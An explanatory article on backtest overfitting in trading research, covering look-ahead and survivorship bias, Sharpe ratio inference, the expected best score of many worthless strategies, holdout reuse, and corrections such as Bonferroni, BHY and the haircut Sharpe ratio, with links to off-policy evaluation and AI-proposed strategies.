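# Backtest overfitting in finance and what it implies for testing AI-proposed strategies on historical data

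## What a backtest is and what it is meant to show

A backtest is a simulation of how a trading strategy would have performed on historical data. The strategy must be written as fixed rules for what to buy, what to sell and when, so that a computer can carry it out. The computer applies those rules to old prices, day by day, and adds up the profits and losses that a trader following them would have made. Investment firms run backtests before they risk money on a new idea, and fund managers show the results to prospective clients.

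Backtests are attractive because they are fast. A live trial of a strategy that trades once a month takes years to yield enough results to judge, and it loses real money if the strategy is bad, whereas twenty years of old prices are available at once. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investment advisers, acknowledges in the Federal Register's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021) that a backtest may help investors understand how a strategy would have behaved in past markets. But the Commission also classes backtested results as "hypothetical performance", and expects that advisers generally cannot put them in advertisements aimed at a mass audience. An adviser calculates a backtest after the period has ended, and can keep altering the strategy until its past results look good, without having lost any money on the versions that failed.

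A good historical score is evidence for a strategy, but how much should it raise anyone's confidence in a strategy that nobody has yet used? Finance has decades of experience with that question. It now matters in other fields too, because AI systems can propose strategies much faster than people can try them out, and a score on past records is often the only easy test available.

### One rule, from idea to live use

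Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give the example of a popular trading rule called crossing moving averages. Each day the trader computes a share's average price over the last *m* days and over the last *n* days, where *m* is smaller than *n*. The trader owns the share whenever the short average is above the long one, and otherwise holds cash. The trader is betting that prices trend, so that a share whose recent prices are above its older ones will keep rising.

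The example below applies the rule to eight days of invented prices, with *m* = 2 and *n* = 4. (In practice, users tend to choose much longer periods, such as 50 and 200 days.) It assumes that cash earns nothing and trading is free.

| Day | Closing price | 2-day average | 4-day average | Position after the close | Trader's return that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 102 | 101.00 | – | – | – |
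| 3 | 101 | 101.50 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 104 | 102.50 | 101.75 | share | – |
| 5 | 106 | 105.00 | 103.25 | share | +1.9% |
| 6 | 103 | 104.50 | 103.50 | share | −2.8% |
| 7 | 101 | 102.00 | 103.50 | cash | −1.9% |
| 8 | 102 | 101.50 | 103.00 | cash | 0.0% |

The trader buys at 104 on day 4 and sells at 101 on day 7, a loss of 2.9%. A real backtest repeats the same arithmetic over thousands of days and usually many shares. It produces a much longer version of the last column, and every performance statistic summarizes that column.

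The return on day 5 belongs to the position that the trader chose after the close on day 4. If a programmer forgets this lag and credits each position with the price change of the day on which it was chosen, the simulated trader owns the share on days 4, 5 and 6, in effect buying at 101 and selling at 103. The same rule then shows a gain of 2.0% instead of a loss of 2.9%, because the simulated trader acted on the closing price of day 4 before day 4 began. This is look-ahead bias, the use in a backtest of information that was not available on the simulated date. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods in Commodity Markets* (2023) describes it as a research bug that does not affect real-time trading.

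If the backtest looks good, the trader may run the rule on current prices with pretend money, and then with real money. The results from that point on make up its live record. The rule is fixed before these prices exist, so neither the trader nor the programmer can fit it to them.

### Trials and held-back data

The idea that prices trend does not imply any particular pair of averages, so the researcher has to choose one, usually by trying many. Each pair scored on the data counts as one trial, whether or not the researcher reports it. If both lengths can be any whole number of days up to 200, there are 19,900 possible pairs, and an ordinary computer can score them all. Most strategies involve more choices than this one. Bailey and colleagues mention entry thresholds, stop losses (the price at which a trader gives up on a losing position) and maximum holding periods, among others.

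Someone who backtests 19,900 pairs and keeps the one with the highest score may have found a real pattern in how prices move, or may have found a pair that fits accidents of that period which will not recur. Choosing a strategy because it fits such accidents is called backtest overfitting. Picking the best of many trials inflates the winning score even when none of the strategies has any merit.

The standard defence is to keep some data back as a holdout. In-sample data are used to design or choose the strategy, and out-of-sample data are used for neither. For example, a researcher might choose the best pair of averages on prices from 2001 to 2015, then score only that pair, and only once, on prices from 2016 to 2020. Bailey and colleagues call a backtest realistic when its in-sample and out-of-sample results are consistent.

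Walk-forward testing repeats the exercise over successive periods. The researcher picks the best pair on 2001–2005 and applies it to 2006, then picks again on 2002–2006 and applies the new choice to 2007, and so on through the data. The joined results from 2006 onward form the score. This is closer to what a trader could have done, because each choice uses only earlier prices. *Dynamics of market indices, Markov chains, and random walking problem* makes a similar distinction between "causal" and "non-causal" backtests, using a rule with a single moving average. If the researcher fits the length of the average to the whole price history, the simulated trades early in that history depend on prices from years later.

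Held-back data protect against overfitting only if they have had no influence on the strategy. A researcher writing in 2021 knows that share prices crashed in March 2020 and then recovered quickly, and this knowledge affects which ideas seem worth testing, even if the researcher never looks at the 2020 data. And if a rule fails on the holdout, and the researcher adjusts it and tests again, the holdout has become in-sample data. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, regard the holdout as unreliable for investment backtests. Their earlier paper singles out as exemplary two researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later, on prices that nobody had yet seen. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods in Commodity Markets* takes the strict view that only live trading is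 out-of-sample. That seems right, although a walk-forward test is still much better than no separation at all.

### The Sharpe ratio and the t-statistic

To compare 19,900 pairs, or two fund managers, we need a single number for each. The usual choice is the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean return above the risk-free rate (the interest on safe government debt) divided by the standard deviation of returns. A strategy that beats government debt by an average of 7.5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.75. Average return isn't enough on its own because anyone can raise it by borrowing money and betting more. Doubling the bet this way doubles both the return above the risk-free rate and the standard deviation, so the Sharpe ratio stays roughly the same.

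Backtests normally produce daily or monthly returns, and analysts convert the result to a yearly figure. If there are *q* returns a year, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

annual Sharpe ratio = (μ / σ) × √*q*.

The square root appears because over a year the mean grows *q*-fold while the standard deviation grows only √*q*-fold. That holds if each return is independent of the one before, which often isn't the case. Lo (2002) showed in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* that multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 is correct only under very special circumstances. In a sample of mutual funds and hedge funds, Lo found that this method could overstate a hedge fund's annual ratio by as much as 65% because of correlation between successive months' returns.

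The Sharpe ratio also has a close relation to the t-statistic, the standard tool for asking whether an average differs from zero by more than chance would explain. For *T* returns, the t-statistic is the average divided by its standard error:

t = μ / (σ / √*T*) = (μ / σ) × √*T*.

A record of *y* years with *q* returns a year contains *T* = *q* × *y* returns. Substituting,

t = (μ / σ) × √*q* × √*y* = annual Sharpe ratio × √*y*.

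The t-statistic equals the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. *Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2015) gives the example of a strategy with 240 monthly returns and an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75. Over those 20 years, t = 0.75 × √20, or about 3.35, and the p-value is 0.0008. If the strategy's true average return were zero, a result at least this far from zero would occur about eight times in ten thousand. With the same ratio over only four years, t falls to 1.5 and the p-value rises to about 0.14, which most statisticians would consider weak evidence.

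The same relation gives a margin of error. When the true Sharpe ratio is zero, an estimate from *y* years of data has a standard error of about 1/√*y*. With one year of data that is 1.0, so about one worthless strategy in six will show a Sharpe ratio above 1 by luck. People who quote Sharpe ratios often leave out this margin of error. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) calls the ratio the dominant metric of investment skill and the inferences drawn from it "routinely flawed". The first pitfall it lists is reporting the estimate without its statistical significance.

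Even a correct p-value is not the probability that the strategy is worthless. That probability also depends on how plausible the strategy was beforehand and what else the researcher tried. Harvey and Liu accept the single-test p-value for a researcher who starts from an economic theory and tests its implications directly, but not for one who tried hundreds of strategies and presents the best.

A backtest has a further limitation, unrelated to the number of trials. A fund that sells insurance against market crashes collects a premium every month, and its returns barely vary until there is a crash. Harvey and Liu warn that strategies of this kind can produce high Sharpe ratios. If the historical sample contains no crash, no formula applied to those returns will reveal the danger.

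### Errors that spoil even a single test

A backtest score can be badly wrong even if a researcher tests only one strategy, once, without adjusting it, because the historical data may differ from what a trader would have faced.

The most familiar problem is missing companies. Suppose a researcher takes the 500 largest American companies of today, downloads their prices for the past twenty years, and tests a rule of buying any share that has fallen by half. The rule will look excellent because every share it buys belongs to a company that survived and is now one of the largest in the country. The companies that went bankrupt aren't in the file. Specialists call this survivorship bias. To avoid it, the researcher needs a list of companies as it stood on each past date, and price data that include the final losses on shares that later disappeared.

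Revised figures cause a similar problem. Governments publish a first estimate of economic output and correct it for years afterwards, and companies sometimes restate their profits. Many databases keep only the latest version, so a backtest that uses them might have the simulated trader acting in April 2008 on a number that wasn't available until 2010. This is also look-ahead bias, but it is harder to spot than a missing lag in the code. A language model trained on text about the test years can also introduce it.

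Trading costs also reduce a strategy's returns. At any moment a share has two prices, a higher one for buyers and a lower one for sellers. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) points out that simple backtests ignore the difference and trade at the midpoint or at the last recorded price. This matters a lot for a strategy that trades often. If the strategy above, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.75, made twenty purchases or sales a year, each costing 0.1% of the amount invested, it would lose 2 percentage points a year. Its mean excess return would drop from 7.5 to 5.5 points, its Sharpe ratio from 0.75 to 0.55, and its t-statistic over twenty years from 3.35 to about 2.5.

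Large orders are harder to simulate because they would have moved the price, and recorded prices don't include that effect. Researchers can add an estimate of it, and *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy* (2024) notes that a simulation can also include more realistic trading costs and practical details such as whole numbers of shares. Many backtests omit these things. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods in Commodity Markets* assumes that its trades don't affect prices and go through instantly at the quoted price, and acknowledges that these assumptions make the backtested performance unrealistically high.

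### The same task outside finance

Many organisations keep records of past situations, the actions taken in them and the outcomes that followed, as a hospital does with patients, treatments and recoveries. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how a new decision rule, or "policy", would perform when the data was logged under a different one. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, use the example of a streaming service that recommends one item at the top of each user's home page. The service logs who the user was, what it recommended and whether the user played it, and wants to estimate from this log how well a new recommendation system would do before showing it to anyone. The practical motive, according to *Off-Policy Evaluation and Counterfactual Methods in Dynamic Auction Environments* (2025), is that live experiments are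 effective but often slow.

The basic method is to reweight the log. Suppose the old system recommended a particular podcast to a certain kind of user 10% of the time, and the new one would recommend it 50% of the time. Each logged recommendation of that podcast to such a user then counts five times. Recommendations that the new system would make less often than the old one count for less than one. The weighted average of the outcomes estimates the new system's success rate.

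This works only if the old system sometimes did what the new one would do. Agarwal and Kakade (2019) state in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* that no plausible estimate exists if the old system never chose the actions the new one would pick. Even if it chose them occasionally, the estimate can be very poor. Douglas and colleagues simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items and a new system that would recommend only the best ten. A log of 1,000 recommendations concentrated on promising items gave as accurate an estimate as a log of 100,000 made uniformly at random.

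A backtest is an instance of this task. The price history is the log, the trading strategy is the new rule, and the aim is to score a rule that nobody followed using records of what happened when people did other things. Backtesting is easier in that it needs no reweighting, because the price record shows what a small holding of any share would have earned, whether or not a given trader held it. The streaming service, by contrast, never learns what a user would have done with an item it did not recommend.

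In both cases, though, the calculation is about the past. Agarwal and Kakade describe off-policy evaluation as estimating what would have happened if the new rule had been in use when the data were collected. They add that this estimate predicts future results only if the conditions that produced the data stay the same. A trader who tests moving averages on data from 2001–2020 relies on the same assumption, although market conditions often change.

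The two fields have already begun to borrow from each other. In *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023) observe that firms often use off-policy evaluation to shortlist the few highest-scoring rules for a live experiment. They treat the shortlist like an investor's portfolio and judge the method that produced it by a version of the Sharpe ratio.

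## What mathematics shows about choosing the best of many backtests

Anyone who scores many strategies and keeps the best one is selecting partly for luck. *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with an old swindle. An adviser writes to 10,240 people, telling half of them that a certain share will rise next month and the other half that it will fall. The next month, the adviser writes only to the 5,120 who received the correct forecast and splits them in the same way. After ten rounds, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row, and they have good reason to be impressed if they don't know how many letters went out at the start.

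A search over backtests can produce the same result without any intent to deceive. A worthless strategy has a 16% chance of showing a Sharpe ratio above 1 on a year of data. If a researcher tries ten such strategies with independent returns, the chance that none exceeds 1 is 0.841¹⁰, or 18%. The researcher therefore has an 82% chance of finding at least one strategy that looks good, even though all ten are worthless.

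### The expected maximum

How good will the best one look? With one year of data, the measured Sharpe ratios of worthless strategies behave like draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Bailey and colleagues therefore need the expected value of the largest of *N* independent draws, for which they use the approximation

E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e)).

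Here Z⁻¹(*p*) is the level that a draw stays below with probability *p*. On average, one draw in *N* exceeds the first level, Z⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*), which for *N* = 100 is the 99th percentile, 2.33. The second level is slightly higher because only one draw in e × *N* exceeds it, where e ≈ 2.718. The formula weights the two levels using the Euler–Mascheroni constant, γ ≈ 0.577, so the result is the lower level plus 57.7% of the gap between them.

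These quantities come from a theorem about extremes. As *N* grows, the distribution of the maximum, once shifted and rescaled, approaches the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below *x* is exp(−e⁻ˣ). All *N* draws fall below the lower level with probability (1 − 1/*N*)ᴺ, which is about 37%, the Gumbel probability at *x* = 0. They all fall below the higher level with probability of about 69%, the Gumbel probability at *x* = 1. These two matches determine the shift and the scale, and γ is the mean of the Gumbel distribution.

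| Trials *N* | Level that 1 draw in *N* exceeds | Level that 1 draw in e × *N* exceeds | Expected maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.28 | 1.79 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 2.33 | 2.68 | 2.53 |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 3.38 | 3.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 4.95 | 4.87 |

The approximation is slightly high for small *N* (the exact value for ten draws is 1.54), but the error is too small to matter here. A researcher who tries ten worthless strategies on a year of data should expect the best one to show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.5, which many investors would be glad to have.

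Keeping a strategy simple offers little protection against overfitting. Bailey and colleagues point out that a rule with seven yes-or-no settings has 2⁷ = 128 versions, and the best of 128 independent trials has an expected Sharpe ratio above 2.6. They conclude that nobody can assess the risk of overfitting in a backtest unless the researcher reports the number of trials, which researchers almost never do. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) provides a correction for readers who have that number.

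### How much data a search needs

More years of data reduce the problem. Because the standard error shrinks as 1/√*y*, the expected best score of *N* worthless strategies on *y* years falls to E[max]/√*y*. Setting this equal to some target ratio *S* and solving for *y* gives what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length:

*y* = (E[max] / *S*)², which is always less than 2 ln(*N*) / *S*².

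The simpler bound holds because the expected maximum of *N* normal draws never exceeds √(2 ln *N*).

In two well-known examples from the 2014 paper, about seven trials are enough to yield a spurious Sharpe ratio of 1 on two years of data, and about 45 trials are enough on five years. The expected maximum is 1.39 for seven trials and 2.24 for 45. Dividing each by the square root of the number of years gives 1.39/√2 = 0.98 and 2.24/√5 = 1.00.

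The name "minimum backtest length" can mislead, because Bailey and colleagues call this length necessary but not sufficient. They also write that anyone who goes beyond 45 trials on five years of data is "almost guaranteed" to produce a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1. This is too strong, since 1 is only the average of the best score. The chance that the best of 45 worthless strategies exceeds 1 is about 44%, and it doesn't reach 95% until about 235 trials. But a 44% chance of being fooled is still high, and reducing it to 5% with 45 trials would take more than nine years of data.

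The next table gives the expected best Sharpe ratio among worthless strategies for backtests of different lengths, and the minimum backtest length for a target ratio of 1.

| Trials *N* | 1 year | 5 years | 20 years | Minimum length for a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 2.5 years |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.57 | 6.4 years |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 10.6 years |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 23.7 years |

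The inflation grows very slowly with the number of trials. Going from a thousand trials to a million raises the expected best score by only half. The length of the price history matters much more, since four times as many years cut the inflation in half. A million trials on 20 years of prices inflate the best score slightly less than 100 trials on five years do. Researchers can easily run more trials, but they cannot get another 20 years of market history on demand. Finer data do not reduce the inflation, because when the true Sharpe ratio is zero, the standard error depends on the number of years, not the number of returns per year. Replacing monthly prices with hourly ones therefore leaves the table unchanged.

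A spurious Sharpe ratio of 3 on ten years of data would take more than 10²⁰ independent trials. For such trials, Bailey, Ger and colleagues are therefore wrong in practice to say that no ratio is high enough to be safe. Their reason is that adding parameters can push an overfitted score to any desired level. But most real strategies have ratios far below 3. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) describes ratios of 0.3 to 0.5 as common among managed futures funds, and calculates that a strategy with a ratio of 0.5 needs 43 years of data to distinguish it from noise with 99.9% confidence, even if it is the only one tested. The best of 100 worthless strategies scores above 0.5 on 20 years of data.

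### Rules fitted to random prices

Bailey and colleagues also ran such a search. They chose a rule that trades once a month, because many traders believe that prices follow the calendar. The rule has four settings: the day of entry, the number of days to hold, the loss at which to exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. These gave 8,800 combinations. They scored every combination on 1,000 daily prices, about four years' worth, generated from a random walk, in which past prices hold no information about future ones.

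The winning rule bought on the 11th business day of each month and held for four days. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.27, and a standard significance test, applied to this rule alone, put the probability that its true ratio was below zero at less than 1%. Yet the simulation contained no real effect. Someone who found such a rule in real prices could easily come up with a reason for it, such as pension contributions arriving mid-month. When it later failed, they might conclude that other traders had discovered the effect and competed it away.

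One winner on one random series could be a fluke, so Bailey, Ger and colleagues repeated a similar search 400 times. Half of these runs tried 55,000 combinations on ten years of simulated prices. The winning rules' Sharpe ratios clustered around 0.9 in-sample but around zero on new random prices. In one run, the winner's ratio fell from 1.59 to −0.18.

Rules based on forecasting equations are, if anything, easier to overfit. In *Backtest overfitting in financial markets*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016) built a program that forecasts random returns from sums, powers and products of earlier returns, adding terms as long as they improve the score. The program tended to reach higher Sharpe ratios than the calendar search.

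### Zero profit or losses

Bailey and colleagues argue that the performance an investor should expect after buying an overfitted strategy depends on whether the strategy's results have memory, meaning that later results depend on earlier ones.

They began with random walks without memory. Each walk had 1,000 steps and represented one year of a strategy's profits, with the first half as in-sample data and the second half as out-of-sample data. When they selected the walk with the highest in-sample Sharpe ratio, that ratio averaged about 1.7 and ranged from 1.2 to 2.6. The out-of-sample ratios averaged zero and ranged from −1.5 to 1.5, so the selection had no effect on average out-of-sample performance. An investor would still pay trading costs, and might lose much more after borrowing in the belief that the ratio of 1.7 was real.

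Then they added memory, in two ways. One was to adjust every walk so that its average over the full year was exactly zero. Any gain in the first half then has to come back as a loss in the second, and the best in-sample performer becomes the worst out-of-sample performer by arithmetic. The other was to let cumulative profit drift back towards a long-run level:

profit now = 0.995 × previous profit + random shock.

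With this coefficient, half of any deviation from the long-run level (here zero) disappears after about 138 steps. A strategy that ends the in-sample period far above that level therefore tends to fall further afterward than the others. In the simulation, higher in-sample ratios were again associated with lower out-of-sample ratios.

The authors conclude from this that, when advisers do not control for overfitting, "good backtest performance is an indicator of negative future results". The proofs need strong assumptions. The competing strategies must have equal volatility in both halves of the data. They must also either have the same full-period average or revert to the same long-run level at the same speed. The most important assumption is that cumulative profit reverts, so that a strategy that has made money is expected to lose it.

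Reversal is only one kind of memory in finance. Bailey and colleagues support their assumption of it by noting that most hedge fund returns are serially correlated. But Lo found that the usual method overstates hedge funds' annual Sharpe ratios, which implies that good months tended to follow good months, the opposite of reversal. Under that kind of memory, a strategy that had done well by luck would keep some of its advantage for a while. Reversal is plausible where a trade has become crowded or a bubble is about to burst, and Bailey and colleagues mention both. For an arbitrary overfitted strategy, an expected return of zero before costs seems the better default. Only measurements of how real strategies decayed after launch can show which case is more common.

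### A holdout used more than once

If a researcher holds back some data and uses it only once, to test the winning strategy, the score has no selection bias, however many strategies the winner beat. Bailey and colleagues, in their paper on the probability of overfitting, object that a holdout takes no account of the number of trials, but a holdout used this way doesn't need to. Their practical objections are stronger. A holdout is often too short to give a conclusive result, and it usually excludes the most recent data from strategy development, though that data may be the most relevant.

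The number of trials matters once the researcher reuses the holdout. Suppose the researcher accepts any strategy that scores above 1 on a five-year holdout. A worthless strategy has only a 1.3% chance of passing. But if the researcher tests another candidate after each failure, the chance that a worthless one has passed reaches 50% after about 54 attempts.

Overfitting gets worse if the researcher also learns from each result. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this on pure noise. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label of +1 or −1, and divided them equally into a training set and a holdout. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set and, as a careful person might, kept only those that correlated with the same sign in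 the holdout. The analyst then let the 500 strongest attributes vote on each label. The true accuracy of any such rule is 50%, but its measured accuracy on the holdout was more than 63%.

Each of the 500 attributes had a tiny accidental correlation with the holdout labels, about 0.015 on average. But the analyst had used the holdout to make sure that all 500 correlations biased the result in the same direction, so they added up to a large error. A trader who adds filters to a strategy one at a time and keeps those that also help on the held-back years is doing the same thing.

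Dwork and colleagues also explain how a few looks at the holdout can cause so much overfitting. If a researcher's decisions depend on the holdout only through *b* pass-or-fail answers, there are at most 2ᵇ sequences of answers, and so at most 2ᵇ strategies the researcher could end up with. The chance of being fooled is therefore at most 2ᵇ times the chance for one strategy fixed in advance. Twenty answers allow for about a million possible strategies, so in the worst case the last row of the tables above applies after only 20 tests.

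Other work on machine learning shows how large this difference can be. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) gives the usual error for *k* questions fixed in advance, on *n* examples, as roughly √(log *k* / *n*). For questions that depend on earlier answers, *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) proves that an analyst who sets out to overfit can reach roughly √(*k* / 2*n*) when there are two possible labels and *k* is well below *n*. With 1,000 questions and 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the first formula gives about 3 percentage points and the second about 22. The slow growth in the tables therefore applies to strategies listed in advance. *MadEvolve* (2026), which describes a system in which language models repeatedly revise trading strategies, cites this slow growth to argue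 that its in-sample Sharpe ratios are too high to be flukes. But an evolutionary search chooses each new variant based on earlier scores, so the number of variants may understate how much it could overfit. *MadEvolve* also used a separate test period, which is better evidence.

In ordinary research, overfitting is rarely as bad as the worst case. Researchers have reported hundreds of results on the 50,000 examples of the ImageNet image-recognition test, and the best models still did well when others collected a new test set in the same way. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes part of this resilience to similarity between the models. However, *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which AI agents entered machine learning competitions and used the same validation data both to guide their search and to choose their final entry. Choosing the entry by its score on the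 hidden test data instead would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain is luck, because this method picks whatever happened to score well on the test. Finance is probably closer to the agents' situation than to ImageNet's, since it has few independent years of data and its real effects are small compared with the noise.

### Related trials and real merit

The tables are calculated for independent trials, but most trials are variants of one idea. A strategy based on 50-day and 200-day moving averages holds the share on almost the same days as one based on 51-day and 200-day averages. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, considers a simple case in which the returns of every pair of strategies have the same correlation ρ. Luck shared by all the strategies cannot help one beat another, so only the luck specific to each strategy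 inflates the winner's score. The expected maximum is therefore multiplied by √(1 − ρ), and the selection bias vanishes as ρ approaches 1. For 1,000 worthless strategies on five years of data, the expected maximum falls from 1.46 at ρ = 0 to 1.03 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.46 at ρ = 0.9.

In the calendar search, for example, the expected best score from 8,800 independent trials on four years of data would have been about 1.9. The actual best was 1.27, roughly what 100 independent trials would give, although a single run provides only a rough estimate of this effective number of trials. Luck shared by all the trials remains, however. If trend-following happened to do well over those years, every pair of averages will look better than it is, and comparing the pairs with each other won't reveal this.

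The tables also assume that every strategy is worthless. If true Sharpe ratios instead follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the noise from using four years of data has the same standard deviation, luck accounts for half the variance in measured ratios. The best of 100 strategies will then have a measured ratio of about 1.79 on average, and its true ratio will average half of that, about 0.89. Subtracting the expected maximum for pure noise, 2.53/√4 = 1.27, from the measured ratio would leave only 0.52. Pav's simulations confirm that this subtraction corrects too much when true ratios follow a bell curve, though it does better for some other distributions.

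In this example, a longer search also finds better strategies. With 1,000 candidates instead of 100, the winner's expected score rises from 1.79 to 2.30 and its expected true ratio from 0.89 to 1.15. The gap between the two grows from 0.90 to 1.15, which is a reason to discount the winner's score but not to search less.

If a strategy's true edge is large enough, its backtested Sharpe ratio needs almost no discount. Suppose a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 2 is backtested alongside 999 worthless ones on 20 years of data. The best of the worthless ones will score about 0.73, while the good one will score about 2, give or take 0.22, so it will rank first practically every time with a score close to its true ratio. If its true ratio were 0.5, it would rank first only about one time in six. Pav simulated one good strategy among 100 and likewise found that the winner's raw score was nearly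 unbiased when the gap between the good strategy and the rest was large. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) reports a compatible result for strategies that combine several forecasting signals. The share of the in-sample ratio that remains out-of-sample rises with the true ratio and the length of the backtest, and falls as the researcher adds signals.

How much to discount a winning backtest therefore depends on how much real merit varies among the candidates, which the researcher has to estimate from the same noisy scores. Assuming that merit follows a bell curve may overstate how good the best strategies are. It implies that a long enough search will find a strategy of any quality, but competition between traders probably removes most of the very good ones.

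## Statistical corrections for the number of trials

Statisticians have developed several ways to adjust the best backtest result for the number of strategies tried. Some test whether a strategy's performance is more than luck, some estimate how good the strategy is, and one checks whether picking the strategy with the best backtest works at all. The data they require ranges from just a p-value and the number of trials to the daily returns of every strategy the researcher tested.

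### Adjusting the p-values

Harvey and Liu compare three standard corrections on six strategies with p-values of 0.005, 0.009, 0.0128, 0.0135, 0.045 and 0.06. The first five would pass if each were judged alone at the usual 5% level.

Bonferroni's method multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, here six. Only the first strategy passes after this correction. The method limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of accepting at least one worthless strategy. It works however the strategies are correlated, because the chance of making at least one error is never more than the sum of the chances of the individual errors.

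Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five, and so on. If a result is lower than the one before it, the earlier figure replaces it. The fourth strategy, for example, gets 3 × 0.0135 = 0.0405, which rises to 0.0512 to match the third, so only the first two strategies pass.

The Benjamini-Hochberg-Yekutieli method (BHY) limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted findings that are false. It multiplies the *i*-th smallest of *M* p-values by *M* × c(*M*) / *i*, where c(*M*) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*M*, or 2.45 for six tests. It then works down from the largest p-value, lowering any adjusted value that exceeds that of the next-larger p-value to match it. The fourth strategy gets 6 × 2.45 / 4 × 0.0135 = 0.0496. The first three have higher adjusted values, so these are lowered to 0.0496, and four strategies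 pass.

| Original p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | BHY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.0496 |
| 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0128 | 0.077 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0135 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| 0.045 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| 0.06 | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| Number that pass at 5% | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Harvey and Liu leave the largest p-value unadjusted. The standard procedure multiplies it by c(*M*) too, which would give the last two strategies adjusted p-values of 0.13 and 0.15. The same four strategies pass either way, but without this multiplication the method's guarantee doesn't hold for strategies with arbitrary correlations.

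Harvey and Liu prefer BHY for finance. They consider the family-wise error rate appropriate for a space mission, where one failed part can be catastrophic, but think an asset manager can accept that some strategies will turn out to be worthless. That is reasonable for a firm that runs dozens of strategies at once, but less so for an investor who puts everything into the single best one, because that investor has no other strategies to offset its failure.

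BHY can also be stricter than Bonferroni. It gives the best of the six strategies an adjusted p-value of 0.0496, compared with 0.030 under Bonferroni. If the other five had looked worthless, the BHY value would have been 6 × 2.45 × 0.005 = 0.0735, and the strategy would have failed. A strategy benefits from BHY only if many of the others tested with it also look good.

### The haircut Sharpe ratio

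Many investment firms simply cut a backtested Sharpe ratio in half. Harvey and Liu replace this rule of thumb with a calculation. If a researcher makes *N* independent trials and the best has a single-test p-value of *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* worthless strategies would do as well is

adjusted p-value = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

They then calculate the Sharpe ratio that would have had this p-value if the researcher had made only one trial. The haircut is the percentage by which that ratio is lower than the original.

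The strategy from the first section has a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years and a p-value of 0.0008. After 200 trials, the adjusted p-value is 1 − 0.9992²⁰⁰ = 0.15. In a single test, a p-value of 0.15 corresponds to a t-statistic of about 1.45. Dividing that by √20 gives an adjusted Sharpe ratio of 0.32, a haircut of 57%.

For other ratios, with the same 20 years and 200 trials, the formula gives very different haircuts.

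| Backtested Sharpe ratio | t-statistic | Adjusted Sharpe ratio | Haircut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.24 | 0.00 | almost 100% |
| 0.60 | 2.68 | 0.07 | 89% |
| 0.75 | 3.35 | 0.32 | 57% |
| 1.00 | 4.47 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 1.50 | 6.71 | 1.32 | 12% |

The haircut is nonlinear because each further step into the tail of the bell curve shrinks the p-value by a larger factor. Correcting for 200 trials multiplies a small p-value by about 200. Near a t-statistic of 3, that cancels most of the evidence. Near 7, it lowers the t-statistic only slightly, because a small drop there is enough to raise the p-value 200-fold. For large t-statistics, correcting for *N* trials subtracts roughly 2 ln(*N*) from the square of *t*, regardless of *t*. A flat 50% discount is therefore too small for a mediocre result, which is probably luck, and too large for a strong one.

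Harvey and Liu conclude that a 50% haircut is too lenient for Sharpe ratios below 0.4 and too harsh for those above 1.0. These boundaries are not general, because the haircut depends on the t-statistic, and therefore on the length of the backtest. In an example for their software, a strategy has a ratio of 1.0 over only ten years. Adjusting for correlation between successive monthly returns lowers this to 0.91, and applying BHY with 100 tests then lowers it to 0.44, a haircut of 52%. By contrast, the "betting against beta" strategy, which favours shares that move little with the market, has a ratio of 0.78, and correcting for 50 trials reduces it by only 7.9%. Its t-statistic is 7.29, which implies about 87 years of data.

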